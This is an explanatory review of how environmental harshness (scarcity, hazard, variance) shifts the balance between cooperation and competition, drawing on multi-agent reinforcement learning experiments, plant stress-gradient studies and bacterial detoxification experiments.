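# Environmental harshness and whether learning agents cooperate or compete

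## What counts as harshness, cooperation and competition

Organisms that share a place affect one another's chances of surviving. A shrub may protect a seedling from the sun or take the water it needs, and animals may hunt together or fight over the kill. Ecologists study how the balance between helping and competing changes with the environment. Computer scientists study a similar question with artificial agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error in a simulated world they share with other learning programs.

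Ecology and multi-agent reinforcement learning seem at first to disagree about whether harshness favors cooperation. Many ecologists think helpful interactions between species matter more in harsher conditions. The stress-gradient hypothesis formalizes this idea, and *Species coexistence in a changing world* extends it to climate change. But in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), agents trained to gather apples learned to shoot at each other more when apples were scarce.

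Some of this disagreement may result from differing definitions. "Harshness" can refer to a food shortage or a forest fire, and "cooperation" can refer to sharing food or to the shade a shrub provides.

### Scarcity, hazard and variance

Harshness here means any condition that lowers what an organism or agent can expect to gain, or how long it can expect to survive. Researchers who study life histories (how organisms time their growth and reproduction) often use the word more narrowly. *Fundamental dimensions of environmental risk* defines harshness as illness and death from outside causes, and treats unpredictability (variation in harshness over time and space) as a separate dimension. In that theory, the effects of both depend on how scarce resources are.

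Scarcity and danger are worth separating because a single scale from mild to harsh would hide their different effects. *Two tiers, not one* (2024) drew on small-scale societies, comparisons between countries and natural experiments, and found that harsh conditions both delayed puberty and sped up the pace of reproduction. Shortage of energy could not explain both effects, so the article gives a separate role to signs of danger. That finding concerns growth and fertility, but scarcity and danger also affected cooperation differently in learning agents. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022) used a game in which a group risks a loss unless enough of its members contribute. Agents contributed more as the risk rose, whereas scarcity made the apple gatherers more aggressive.

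In a simulation, each kind of harshness is a number that the experimenter can change. Scarcity is a low supply relative to the number of agents or to what each needs. Leibo and colleagues controlled it by changing how long an apple takes to grow back after an agent picks it. A hazard is a source of loss or death other than scarcity. In *Cooperative control of environmental extremes by artificial intelligent agents* (Sánchez-Fibla, Moulin-Frier and Solé, 2022), every tree in a small forest has a slight chance of catching fire at each step. Fire spreads to neighbouring trees, and an agent standing in it loses far more than it gains from a piece of fruit.

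Variance is how widely gains differ around the same average. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes tests that add random noise, averaging zero, to every reward, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in one test and 0.1 in another. This noise does not lower the expected gain. Variance is harsh for an animal that must eat every few days, because a run of bad luck can kill it even where food is plentiful on average. An agent that only adds up points has no minimum it must reach to survive, and noise mostly makes learning harder for it.

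These settings are not always independent. In the forest model, trees both bear the fruit and spread the fire, so slower regrowth means less food but also less to burn. *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (2025) separated food supply from danger better. Its foragers searched for 6,000 rewarding targets in ten patches, and the experiment varied the number of harmful patches and the size of the penalty while keeping the supply of targets the same. But foragers still had to detour around the harmful patches, which made the food harder to reach.

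### Help with and without a cost

The classic case of plants helping plants is the nurse shrub, under which cactus seedlings survive better than in the open. Dudley (2015), in *Plant cooperation*, notes that the seedlings give the shrub no known benefit in return. The shrub's canopy evolved to suit its own leaf temperature, photosynthesis and water loss, and the shelter is a by-product. Ecologists call this facilitation, meaning that one organism benefits a neighbour by its presence or activity, whether or not the helper loses anything by it. *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales* limits the term to cases where neither species is harmed, but Dudley notes that some definitions allow harm to the helper.

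Facilitation can become more important under stress even if the helper's behaviour doesn't change. For example, a plant that casts the same amount of shade helps its neighbours more in a drought.

Cooperation within a group is usually a harder problem. *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species* (Bronstein and Sridhar, 2024) gives two of the many definitions of cooperation. One is acting together towards a shared goal, and the other is behaviour that benefits another individual and that selection favours because of that benefit. They argue that an individual must usually invest something in cooperation to get something back, so others can take the benefit without investing. This problem doesn't arise with the nurse shrub, because it provides shade without any extra investment.

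Species boundaries are only a rough guide to this difference. Dudley counts help that directly benefits the helper as cooperation and reserves "altruism" for help that requires a sacrifice. *Ecology and evolution of facilitation among symbionts* reports the view that cooperating with an unrelated member of one's own species is much like cooperating with a member of another. For a comparison with learning agents, the helper's sacrifice matters more than whether the two belong to the same species. Evidence that help requiring no sacrifice becomes more valuable under stress does not show that anyone will sacrifice more to help.

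Competition covers anything one party does that reduces what another can get, even without an attack. A plant that grows tall in a dense stand gets more light and shades its neighbours, but Dudley cites studies in which plants in shorter groups did better overall. A plant that stays short is in effect cooperating, because it gives up light to the benefit of the others. Restraint also counts as cooperation in the apple game, where a cooperative agent is one that rarely fires. In Wolfpack, the second game from the same researchers, cooperation means hunting together, which takes active coordination.

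Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of an agent's whole pattern of behaviour, judged by its effect on others. A single action, such as a step to the left, is neither cooperative nor selfish.

### Selection, learning and fixed policies

Behaviour can change because some individuals leave more descendants than others. In the standard mathematical model of this process, the replicator equation, a strategy spreads when its payoff is above the population average and declines when it is below. Many models work in much the same way but replace birth and death with imitation, so that individuals copy a more successful neighbour. In these models, harsh conditions change which strategies survive, without any individual having to work anything out.

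Learning happens within one lifetime. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* defines it broadly as a change in behaviour that results from individual experience. Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues' agents learn in this sense, although the paper describes them as "evolving", because the same thirty agents adjust their behaviour over thousands of episodes, and an agent that is burned loses points but its lineage does not end.

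An individual can also respond to new conditions without learning, because its existing rule prescribes different actions in different situations. *Reflections on the Role of Differentiation Processes in Forming Behavioral Phenotypes* calls the biological counterpart activational plasticity, an immediate response from a nervous system already in place, and contrasts it with the slower developmental changes that shape the system. A trained neural network with fixed connections responds in this way, as does a language model that meets a food shortage in a simulated world and receives no further training there. The model's reaction reflects its earlier training, so we can infer little from it about what the model would learn if the shortage lasted.

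How an organism adapts depends on how its environment changes, according to *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2020). Constant environments favour innate behaviour, and variable ones favour switching between innate responses. Learning helps when conditions differ noticeably between generations but change slowly enough within a generation for past experience to be useful.

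Results for one process may not hold for another. *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games* (2020) compared reinforcement learning with two decision rules without learning, in a model with a changing environment. Learning made cooperation more likely when the conflict between individual and group interest was weak, and less likely when it was strong.

### How a learning agent works

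Most of these simulations use reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The agent's policy is the rule that links what it observes to what it does. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 per step by default, so an apple 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an apple now. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would count for almost nothing.

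In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. This is the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes that action now and the highest-valued actions afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the agent picks an apple worth 1, and the best action in the new situation has a value of 3. If γ is 0.99, the new evidence gives 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. If α is 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 2 to 3.97, to about 2.2.

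The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to discover alternatives. The apple gatherers acted entirely at random at first and one time in ten by the end. They saw their world as a coloured grid with too many possible states to list in a table, so a small neural network produced the estimates.

The agent's update rule doesn't refer to hunger, danger or other agents, so harshness can affect what the agent learns only by changing the situations it meets and the rewards that follow its actions.

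With several agents, the setting becomes a Markov game. At every step all the agents act at once, the next state depends on the current state and all their actions, and each agent receives its own reward. Each agent may see only part of the world. The apple gatherers were independent learners, meaning each treated the other as part of the environment and did not model how it learned. To either agent, the world keeps changing for no visible reason as the other's policy changes. An independent learner can still learn to respond to another agent's past behaviour, but only if its observations include that behaviour. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) criticises many earlier studies for letting agents see only their own previous actions.

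Patience seems to favour whichever behaviour is rewarded later, which may be cooperation or aggression. Zheng and colleagues report that pairs of Q-learners in a repeated dilemma cooperated most when they gave weight both to past experience and to future reward. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) likewise finds, through mathematical analysis, that learning can lead self-interested agents to cooperate if they value the future over short-term temptation. But in both of the games that Leibo and colleagues built, agents that discounted the future less were quicker to defect. In the apple-gathering game, shooting a rival earns nothing at the time but lets the agent gather apples without interference later.

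### Payoffs, greed and fear

Game theory describes a conflict between individual and common interest with four numbers. R is the reward each party gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues call a game a social dilemma when it meets these conditions:

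- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being the lone cooperator.
- 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- Either T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

Greed and fear refer to the order of the payoffs and imply no emotion in the agents. Greed means that an agent does better by defecting when its partner cooperates, and fear means that it does better by defecting when its partner defects. In the matrices below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent whose move labels the row.

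The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed (4 > 3) and fear (1 > 0), so defecting pays whatever the other does:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Chicken, which biologists often call the Snowdrift game, involves greed but not fear. Dudley suggests that plants sharing one root fungus may face this game. A plant does better to feed the fungus if no other plant does, and to freeload if the others already feed it.

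| Chicken | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the Stag Hunt, players have a reason to defect out of fear but not out of greed. Each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, so the only reason to defect is doubt that the other will.

| Stag Hunt | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
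| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Agents in a simulated world usually have no single action for cooperating or defecting, so researchers have to estimate the four payoffs. Leibo and colleagues trained agents under different conditions, sorted the resulting policies into cooperative and defecting ones, matched them against each other, and entered the average rewards in a matrix. If that matrix meets the conditions above, the world is a sequential social dilemma, in which cooperation and defection are learned policies carried out over many steps.

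In the apple game, the cooperative policies came from agents trained where apples were plentiful or conflict achieved little, and the defecting ones from agents trained where apples were scarce and a hit removed a rival for longer. The matrix shows what kind of conflict those policies create when they meet. Because scarcity was used to sort the policies, the matrix can't also be evidence that scarcity causes defection. That evidence comes from a separate count of how often the agents fired. *SocialJax* (2025), a more recent suite of such environments, instead takes its cooperators from agents trained on a shared reward and its defectors from agents trained on individual rewards. Several of its environments are mainly problems of greed.

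### Borrowing from human ecology

Human behavioural ecology studies how environmental conditions shaped human behaviour. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier propose using its hypotheses to design environments for learning agents, mainly because no one has the computing power to try every possible environment. Human evolution is one case known to have produced a wide range of skills, and researchers have data and testable hypotheses about it. Familiar ecologies also make results easier to judge, by measures such as equality and sustainability. They add that AI research has already gained from research on child development, and that ecologists have begun to borrow from reinforcement learning.

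The proposal is relevant to harshness because it links a variable climate to changes in food supply and exposure to predators, which alter the pressures to cooperate and compete. It also discusses the hypothesis that human cooperation began in situations like the Stag Hunt, where people needed one another to find food, rather than in situations that required sacrifice. If so, an experiment built on a Prisoner's Dilemma gives its agents a harder problem than early humans faced.

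The hypotheses are hard to apply directly to learning agents because human behavioural ecology usually assumes that genetic and psychological constraints can be ignored when working out which behaviour is best in a given environment. Learning agents have constraints that are hard to ignore. Leibo and colleagues found that larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in the apple game but more cooperative in Wolfpack, apparently because aiming at a rival and hunting as a pair are both difficult skills to learn. An agent's behaviour under harsh conditions therefore depends on what it is able to learn as well as on which behaviour is rewarded.

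## What plants do along stress gradients

The stress-gradient hypothesis began on the shores of Rhode Island in the 1970s and 1980s, when the ecologist Mark Bertness noticed that seaweeds and barnacles above the tides survived the heat only in groups. According to Brown University, where Bertness worked, this suggested that organisms under stress were better off together even though they competed.

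In 1994 Bertness and Ragan Callaway generalized the idea, predicting that competition would dominate in mild conditions and that facilitation would become more common as physical stress or grazing increased. Ecologists have tested this mostly on plants. Plants stay in place, so a researcher can remove a plant's neighbours and see whether it does better or worse without them.

### Shelter and competition from the same neighbour

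A plant can help its neighbours by shading the soil, which keeps the ground cooler and slows evaporation. It may also break the wind, build up nutrients in the soil or keep grazing animals away. But it takes water, light and nutrients that its neighbours could have used. Experiments usually measure the difference between the benefit and the harm.

Shade can help and harm a plant at the same time. In *Competition and facilitation structure plant communities under nurse tree canopies*, Al-Namazi, El-Bana and Bonser (2017) report a midday soil temperature of 37°C under acacia trees in western Saudi Arabia, compared with 47°C just outside the canopy. The canopy also blocked almost nine tenths of the light that plants can use. On balance, this shade helps herbs that would otherwise overheat but harms those that are short of light.

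Stress can make the net effect of neighbouring plants more positive in two ways. The same shelter may become more valuable, as shade does in a drought, or competition may weaken. A plant stunted by cold takes less from the soil, and a neighbour stunted by the same cold has little use for the extra nutrients. Weaker competition makes the measured effect of neighbours more positive even though no plant is getting more help.

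Most discussions of the hypothesis simply add the benefits and harms. Díaz-Sierra, Rietkerk and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitation and competition deconstructed*, tested this approach in a mathematical model of dryland plants. It worked when water shortage was the only stress, but not when the model included grazing.

### Removing the neighbours

In the standard experiment, researchers choose "target" plants at a mild site and a harsh site. They clear the neighbours from around some of the targets, leave the others alone, and later compare survival, growth or reproduction. A common way to express the result is the relative interaction index:

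RII = (with − without) / (with + without)

Here "with" is the target's performance among neighbours and "without" is its performance after they are removed. The index runs from −1 to 1. Negative values mean competition, positive values mean facilitation, and zero means the neighbours make no difference overall.

Suppose a target plant at the mild site grows to 6 grams among neighbours and 10 grams alone. The index is (6 − 10) / (6 + 10) = −0.25. At the harsh site, it grows to 3 grams among neighbours and 2 grams alone, so the index is (3 − 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.2. The sign has changed, as the hypothesis predicts. But the plant with neighbours is still half as large at the harsh site as at the mild one, and neighbours increase growth by only 1 gram at the harsh site, whereas they reduce it by 4 grams at the mild site.

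We also can't tell from the index why the sign changed. At the harsh site, neighbours might add 2 grams by sheltering the target and take away 1 gram by competing with it, or they might add 1 gram and take away nothing. Both give 3 grams and an index of 0.2. To separate the two, researchers need further treatments, such as artificial shade or extra water.

*Positive interactions among alpine plants increase with stress* (Callaway, Brooker and colleagues, 2002) reports the best-known removal experiment, which covered 115 species in 11 mountain ranges around the world. Each location had a lower, subalpine site and a higher, alpine one. The researchers removed every plant within 10 centimetres of each target plant, then compared these targets with undisturbed ones after two growing seasons. The teams set up the plots between 1996 and 1999, according to Callaway and Lortie (2017), who published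 the data.

Neighbours had a negative overall effect at many lower sites and a positive one at all high sites, according to the University of Zurich's *relative neighbour effect*. These are averages across species, and some cushion plants may do worse with neighbours even at high altitude.

Because the teams followed one protocol on several continents, differences in method are unlikely to explain the result. But they compared only two heights per mountain range, which isn't enough to show whether facilitation keeps increasing further up. Mountains are also a favourable place to test the hypothesis, since the main stress is cold, and a plant can shelter its neighbour from cold without using anything up.

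### The dispute over drylands

The evidence from dry places is less clear. In 2005 Fernando Maestre, Fernando Valladares and James Reynolds combined the results of field experiments in arid environments and concluded that the hypothesis did not hold there as a general rule. The effect of neighbours depended heavily on what the experimenters measured. Yang, Gómez-Aparicio and colleagues (2022), in *Net plant interactions are highly variable and weakly dependent on climate*, note that the 2005 analysis found significant effects on survival and growth but none on plant density or seed production.

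Christopher Lortie and Callaway replied in 2006 with a re-analysis that supported the hypothesis. One of their concerns was whether stress really varied along the supposed stress gradients. A site with less rain is not harsher for a plant that grows equally well there. Maestre and his co-authors answered the same year that the hypothesis still did not fit every relationship between stress and plant interactions.

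*Global shifts towards positive species interactions with increasing environmental stress* (He, Bertness and Altieri, 2013) later gave an example of the problem. In an earlier experiment in Spain, a tussock grass had competed with a shrub at both ends of a rainfall gradient, and many ecologists took this as evidence against the hypothesis. He and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that rainfall had not limited plant performance on bare ground. When they instead ranked the sites by how well the target plants grew alone, facilitation did increase with stress.

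Their own meta-analysis covered 727 tests from 206 studies on six continents. They included only studies that compared the same species across stress levels, because a change of species could otherwise be mistaken for a change in behaviour. They also required that target plants without neighbours perform at least 10% worse at the stressful site than at the less stressful one. The average drop was about 55%.

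The results differed by type of stress and by what the studies measured:

| Type of stress | Effect on survival, from low to high stress | Effect on growth, from low to high stress |
|---|---|---|
| Physical (such as salt, cold or wind) | Facilitation becomes stronger | Competition turns into facilitation |
| Resource (water, nutrients or light) | No clear effect turns into facilitation | Competition weakens |
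| Grazing | Competition turns into facilitation | Competition weakens |

None of these combinations shifted towards competition. Bertness considered the matter settled, and Brown University announced that the analysis "definitively" showed that the hypothesis was true.

The table supports a more limited conclusion, because a "shift towards facilitation" often meant only that neighbours did less harm. During a drought, a neighbour might improve a plant's chance of surviving but slow its growth, so a study would report competition if it measured only growth and facilitation if it measured only survival. Growth results also affect the total most, since it includes 452 tests of growth, 205 of survival and 70 of reproduction.

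Requiring plants to do worse at the stressful site can also bias the results, because the performance of plants without neighbours determines both how stressful a site looks and how helpful the neighbours look. If the cleared plots at the harsh site do badly by chance, the study is more likely to qualify and its neighbours will appear more helpful. Chance can't easily explain a pattern across hundreds of tests with an average drop of 55%, but it may have enlarged the measured shifts.

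About 95% of the studies compared only two or three levels of stress, so He et al. could not test whether facilitation rises and then falls as stress increases. That possibility had by then become one of the main objections to the hypothesis.

### Shortage of a resource and other kinds of stress

In 2009 the two sides of the dryland dispute wrote a paper together. Maestre, Callaway, Valladares and Lortie proposed that whether neighboring plants help each other or compete depends on the kind of stress and the species involved.

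They separated shortages of a resource, such as water, from stresses like cold or salt, which is close to the distinction between scarcity and hazard. A shrub can shield a seedling from icy wind without using up any warmth, but a shrub that shades a seedling in a drought also takes up water, and if there is very little, its roots may take more than its shade saves. The meta-analysis from 2013 partly supports this. For growth, physical stress turned competition into facilitation, while resource shortage only weakened the competition. But for survival, neighbours became helpful under both.

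The 2009 paper also distinguished competitive species, which grow fast and use a lot of resources, from stress-tolerant species, which grow slowly but endure bad conditions. It predicted that the hypothesis would hold most often when a competitive species shelters a stress-tolerant one. When both plants have the same strategy and the stress is lack of water, neighbours could be harmful at both ends of the gradient.

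Strategy seems to matter for the herbs under the Saudi acacias, but not in the way predicted. Al-Namazi and colleagues chose four target species, two more common near the trunk and two more common at the hotter edge of the canopy. Under ten trees, they cleared a circle 50 centimetres wide around half of the target plants in each place, then harvested and weighed the targets after about two months.

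Near the trunk, neighbours held back all four species. They reduced the weight of *Salvia aegyptiaca*, a sage that dominates the shaded centre, by about 46%. At the edge the effect reversed, and sage plants without neighbours weighed about 71% less than those with them. *Fagonia indica*, the other species of the centre, showed the same reversal, but the effects were smaller. The two edge species gained nothing from neighbours in either place.

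So only the species that tolerated heat poorly benefited from neighbors. This makes sense if shelter most helps plants that are far from their preferred conditions. He and colleagues likewise say that plants with little tolerance for stress often benefit from facilitation and that stress-tolerant plants often provide it, roughly the reverse of the pairing in the 2009 paper. Their meta-analysis also found that strong and weak competitors shifted in the same direction under stress, with strong competitors typically becoming less harmful and weak ones becoming helpful.

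The Saudi experiment lasted only one growing season, and the researchers cut the neighbours at ground level because digging up the roots would have damaged the target plants. But it shows how much the interactions between plants can change over a few metres. A botanist who sampled only the centre of the canopy would find competition, even though the landscape is among the harshest on Earth.

### Collapse under extreme stress

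Many ecologists now think that facilitation often peaks at moderate stress and declines when conditions become extreme, following a hump-shaped curve instead of rising steadily. In some versions of this model, the effect of neighbours falls to zero, and in others it turns back into competition.

Hou, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthetic Review of Feedbacks and Drivers of Shrub–Grass Interaction*, report such curves for several kinds of stress. In Oregon, sagebrush increased the reproductive potential of grasses more as drought grew, up to a point, and then less. In south-eastern Spain, a shrub went from helping the plants beneath it to competing with them as drought intensified. Tamarisk shrubs and the plants around them went from competition to facilitation as the soil became saltier, but the facilitation collapsed once the salt exceeded what the plants could tolerate.

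Stress also harms the sheltering plant, which gives less shelter if it shrinks or loses its leaves. Conditions may also become so harsh that the plant underneath dies even with shelter.

In the model by Díaz-Sierra and colleagues, the help one plant gives another can rise and then fall as drought worsens, even if the sheltering plant stays healthy. This "nurse" plant improves the soil so that more rain sinks in, and a second plant depends on that water. Bare soil absorbs half of the rain, and soil under a very dense nurse absorbs nearly all of it. The nurse can therefore add at most half of the rainfall to the soil, which is 200 millimetres in a year with 400 millimetres of rain but only 50 in a year with 100.

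The nurse plant also uses water, and because its growth in the model depends on light, its water use does not fall along with the rain. As the climate gets drier, the second plant needs the extra water more, but there is less of it to gain and the nurse still uses its share. The nurse's net effect therefore rises to a maximum and then falls. Varying grazing instead of rainfall produced several different curves, depending on which interactions the model included.

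The effect of neighbours also depends on how many there are. In *Density-dependence tips the change of plant–plant interactions under environmental stress*, Zhang and Tielbörger (2020) grew thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small laboratory plant) at four levels of salt, with between 2 and 20 plants in a pot. Without added salt, competition increased with the number of neighbours. Under salt stress, neighbours helped most at an intermediate density, and this density rose with the amount of salt.

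In pots with 15 or 20 plants, the effect of neighbours became steadily more positive as salt increased, as the original hypothesis predicts. In pots with 2 or 3 plants, the effect became more positive at first, then declined at the highest salt level. A computer simulation of individual plants produced the same pattern. The decline probably occurs because a few stunted plants can't shade enough soil or take up enough salt to help each other much.

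This could explain some of the collapses in facilitation seen in the field. The harshest sites often have the sparsest vegetation, so plants there may have too few neighbours to help them, and a denser stand might still do well. The experiment also used a single species, so every plant competed with its neighbours for the same resources. Even so, when salinity was high enough, the benefits of having neighbours outweighed the competition.

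Salt marshes provided much of the evidence behind the 1994 paper, and the pattern is complicated there too. Pellegrini, Incerti and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding and Soil Properties Control Plant Intra- and Interspecific Interactions*, compared two marsh plants in stands dominated by their own species and in stands dominated by the other. They concluded that their results supported the hypothesis and that soil properties mattered more than flooding. But on clay soils, more flooding made one species do better in stands of the other, while the second did worse in stands of the first. They could not tell whether the species that benefited was getting help or just escaping competition with its own kind.

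### How often plants help and how much

The original hypothesis was about how common facilitation is, but most removal experiments measure how strongly a few chosen plants affect each other. The two don't always change together.

Gallien, Zurell and Zimmermann (2018), in *Frequency and intensity of facilitation reveal opposing patterns along a stress gradient*, estimated how common and how strong facilitation was in 1,134 vegetation plots around Zermatt, Switzerland. They grouped plots with very similar conditions and counted a pair of species as facilitation if one was more likely to be present, and covered more ground, where the other, more abundant species grew. They measured the strength of facilitation by the increase in cover.

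The gradient ran from warm and dry to cold and wet, so each end was harsh for a different reason. Facilitation was strongest at the cold end, but a larger share of species took part in it at the dry end. Whether facilitation "increases with stress" therefore depended on whether it was measured by its strength or by the share of species involved.

López, Valdivia and colleagues (2013), in *Co-occurrence Patterns along a Regional Aridity Gradient of the Subtropical Andes*, found no support for either the steady increase or the hump. They recorded which plants grew together at 25 sites in Bolivia and Argentina, where annual rainfall ranged from 90 to about 450 millimetres, and compared the pattern at each site with 5,000 random arrangements of the same species. When they analysed all species together, plants shared the small sampling squares less often than expected by chance, which suggests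 competition. Shrubs and cacti tended to grow together, but the strength of this tendency fluctuated along the gradient. Herbs showed a shallow U-shaped curve, the opposite of the predicted hump.

This is a serious negative result because it covers whole communities, whereas most experiments test a few species that researchers may have picked because they expected an effect. Its weaknesses are that the mildest site was already semi-arid, so the gradient had no low-stress end, and that plants can grow together for other reasons, such as growing well in the same patch of soil.

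Spatial patterns may also reveal facilitation better than they reveal competition. In *Facilitation and competition on gradients in alpine plant communities*, Choler, Michalet and Callaway (2001) compared spatial patterns with the results of removal experiments in the western Alps. Plants tended to grow close together at high and exposed sites, where the experiments showed facilitation. But they did not tend to grow apart at any of the sites where the experiments showed competition.

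### Whether harsh regions have more facilitation

Most ecologists now seem to accept the hypothesis as a rule of thumb for comparing mild and harsh conditions. Díaz-Sierra and colleagues describe a large body of evidence supporting this use, and researchers have also applied the idea to microbes. Ecologists agree much less about the shape of the curve, or about whether harsh regions of the world have more facilitation than mild ones.

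Yang and colleagues analysed 10,502 comparisons of plants growing with and without neighbours, taken from 1,220 publications. Competition was more common than facilitation in every biome and for each of the five measures of performance, from seedling emergence to abundance. No climate variable explained as much as 4% of the variation in the effect of neighbours. Even in tundra, where earlier studies had often reported facilitation, neighbours had a positive effect only on abundance.

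This finding need not contradict the 2013 meta-analysis, because the two made different comparisons. He and colleagues followed the same plants from better to worse conditions. Yang and colleagues compared different plants in different climates, and where a study had added water or fertiliser, they used only the plots closest to natural conditions. Desert plants are adapted to drought and may be under no more strain than forest plants are in a forest. López and colleagues describe a version of this argument, in which the share of strained species and the overall amount of facilitation both stay about the same along a gradient. If that is right, a sudden drought could make neighbours more valuable even though permanently dry regions have no more facilitation than wet ones.

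*The importance of competition and facilitation for global tree diversity* (Xu, Detto and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found the opposite trend to the one the hypothesis predicts. The study analysed about 2.7 million trees in 17 large forest plots. For each species, it compared the number of other trees within two metres with the number expected by chance. More neighbours than expected suggested facilitation, and fewer suggested competition. Near the equator the two were about equally common. The share of species with extra neighbours fell towards colder, higher latitudes, and latitude (adjusted for altitude) accounted for 74% of the differences between plots.

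Xu and colleagues suggest that tropical forests have more trees that enrich the soil with nitrogen, more partnerships with helpful fungi, and canopies that protect seedlings better. The evidence for the canopy effect is thin, since leaving out the largest tenth of the trees weakened the link with latitude only from 77% to 71%. The evidence is also indirect, as they acknowledge, because it comes from where trees stand rather than from experiments that remove them. Nearly all the plots are tropical or subtropical. The exception, in Utah, contributed just 14 species, so the study provides little evidence about the kind of cold in which the alpine experiments found facilitation.

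Shelter can also be valuable in both mild and harsh places. Gleiser, Alcántara and colleagues (2026), in *Canopy Plants Safeguard the Taxonomic and Phylogenetic Diversity of Recruiting Plants Worldwide*, examined young plants in 142 communities, from humid to arid. They expected established plants to protect the diversity of seedlings more in drier places. An average community had about 26 species of young plants under canopies and 19 in the open, but this advantage was similar at all levels of aridity. Only one measure, which weights each species by how common it is, changed as they had predicted, with open ground scoring higher in humid places and canopies scoring higher in dry ones.

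*Traditional Removal Strategies Mitigate Shrub Encroachment Driven by Canopy Competition* (2025) found that shrubs on the Tibetan Plateau competed with the herbs around them at every elevation. The paper offers two explanations. The herbs were competitive species, not the stress-tolerant kind that should benefit according to the 2009 paper, and there were no grazing animals for the shrubs to keep away.

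Both explanations are plausible, but researchers proposed them after seeing the result. Ecologists can now attribute a failed prediction to the type of stress, the species, the density of plants, the choice of measure, or a gradient that was too harsh or too mild. Some evidence supports each of these, but together they make the hypothesis hard to refute unless researchers say in advance which conditions apply. Few field studies have controlled more than one or two of these factors at a time.

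## Stress and cooperation in microbes, animals and people

Microbes can respond to stress by changing what they release into their surroundings, and animals and people can change how they treat one another. Their responses are therefore closer to a learning agent's than those of plants, which can't decide to give their neighbours more shade in a bad year. Experiments on microbes can also isolate the effect of one factor more easily than field studies of plants, because a researcher can change one chemical in a flask and leave everything else alone.

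### Bacteria that clean up a poison

Many bacteria break down substances that would otherwise kill them. This helps each cell survive, and if the poison is in a shared liquid, it also protects the cell's neighbours. In a mild environment, a cell affects its neighbours only by eating food they could have used, whereas in a toxic one, their survival may also depend on it removing the poison.

In *Toxicity drives facilitation between 4 bacterial species*, Piccardi, Vessman and Mitri (2019) studied bacteria from metalworking fluid, an industrial liquid that contains oils bacteria can eat and chemicals meant to kill them. They grew four species alone and in pairs for 12 days. Only *Comamonas testosteroni* reliably survived alone. *Agrobacterium tumefaciens* survived alone in some flasks, and the other two died out. *C. testosteroni* helped all three of the others, and two of them helped it in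 return.

The researchers then made life easier for the bacteria in three ways. When they added amino acids as food, the two species that could now grow well alone began to compete, while the two for which the fluid was still toxic kept benefiting from other species. When they replaced the fluid with a non-toxic medium, every interaction became negative, except that one species that couldn't grow alone still benefited from the others. They also let *A. tumefaciens* and *C. testosteroni* adapt to the fluid separately for ten weeks. Afterward, *A. tumefaciens* tolerated the fluid better, and *C. testosteroni* harmed *A. tumefaciens* instead of helping it.

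A mathematical model of the same process predicted facilitation where toxicity was high and food was moderate. With too little food, the bacteria died even when together, because they couldn't grow enough to clear the poison. Ecologists report a similar collapse of facilitation in plants under extreme stress.

Piccardi and colleagues avoid calling what they saw "cooperation", because they had no evidence that the bacteria had evolved to help each other. They also paired *C. testosteroni* with six strains it had never encountered. Four of these could survive only in its presence, and three helped it in return, which suggests that the benefits were accidental.

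They could not be sure that detoxification was the cause, because metalworking fluid is a complicated mixture. Di Martino, Picot and Mitri (2024), in *Oxidative stress changes interactions between 2 bacterial species from competitive to facilitative*, therefore used the same two main species with a single food source, linoleic acid. This fatty acid reacts with air to form reactive oxygen compounds, which kill *A. tumefaciens* at high concentrations but do not harm *C. testosteroni*.

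At a concentration of 0.1%, *A. tumefaciens* grew less than a tenth as much with *C. testosteroni* as it did alone, but at 0.75% it grew about fifty times as much. Adding an antioxidant every day at the higher concentration removed the poison but left the food. *A. tumefaciens* then grew well alone, and the presence of *C. testosteroni* cut its growth to about a fifth. The two species had been competing for food all along, but the benefit of detoxification had outweighed the competition.

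Like a nurse shrub, *C. testosteroni* neither gained nor lost measurably from its neighbour at either concentration. The rescue may be temporary, because the model predicted that *C. testosteroni* would eventually displace *A. tumefaciens* at every concentration. Under toxic conditions, *C. testosteroni* only delayed *A. tumefaciens*'s extinction.

Soil bacteria may interact in a similar way around toxic metals. *Exploring Bacterial Interactions Under the Stress Gradient Hypothesis in Response to Selenium* (Harris and Bennett, 2025) reviews research on selenium, which damages cells and causes malformed proteins. Some bacteria turn its soluble, toxic forms into elemental selenium or into gases that escape from the soil. Other microbes turn elemental selenium back into soluble, toxic forms, but three to four times more slowly. Harris and Bennett predict that bacteria will mostly compete at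 low selenium levels and that species able to detoxify it will help others survive at high levels. The review reports no new experiment, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

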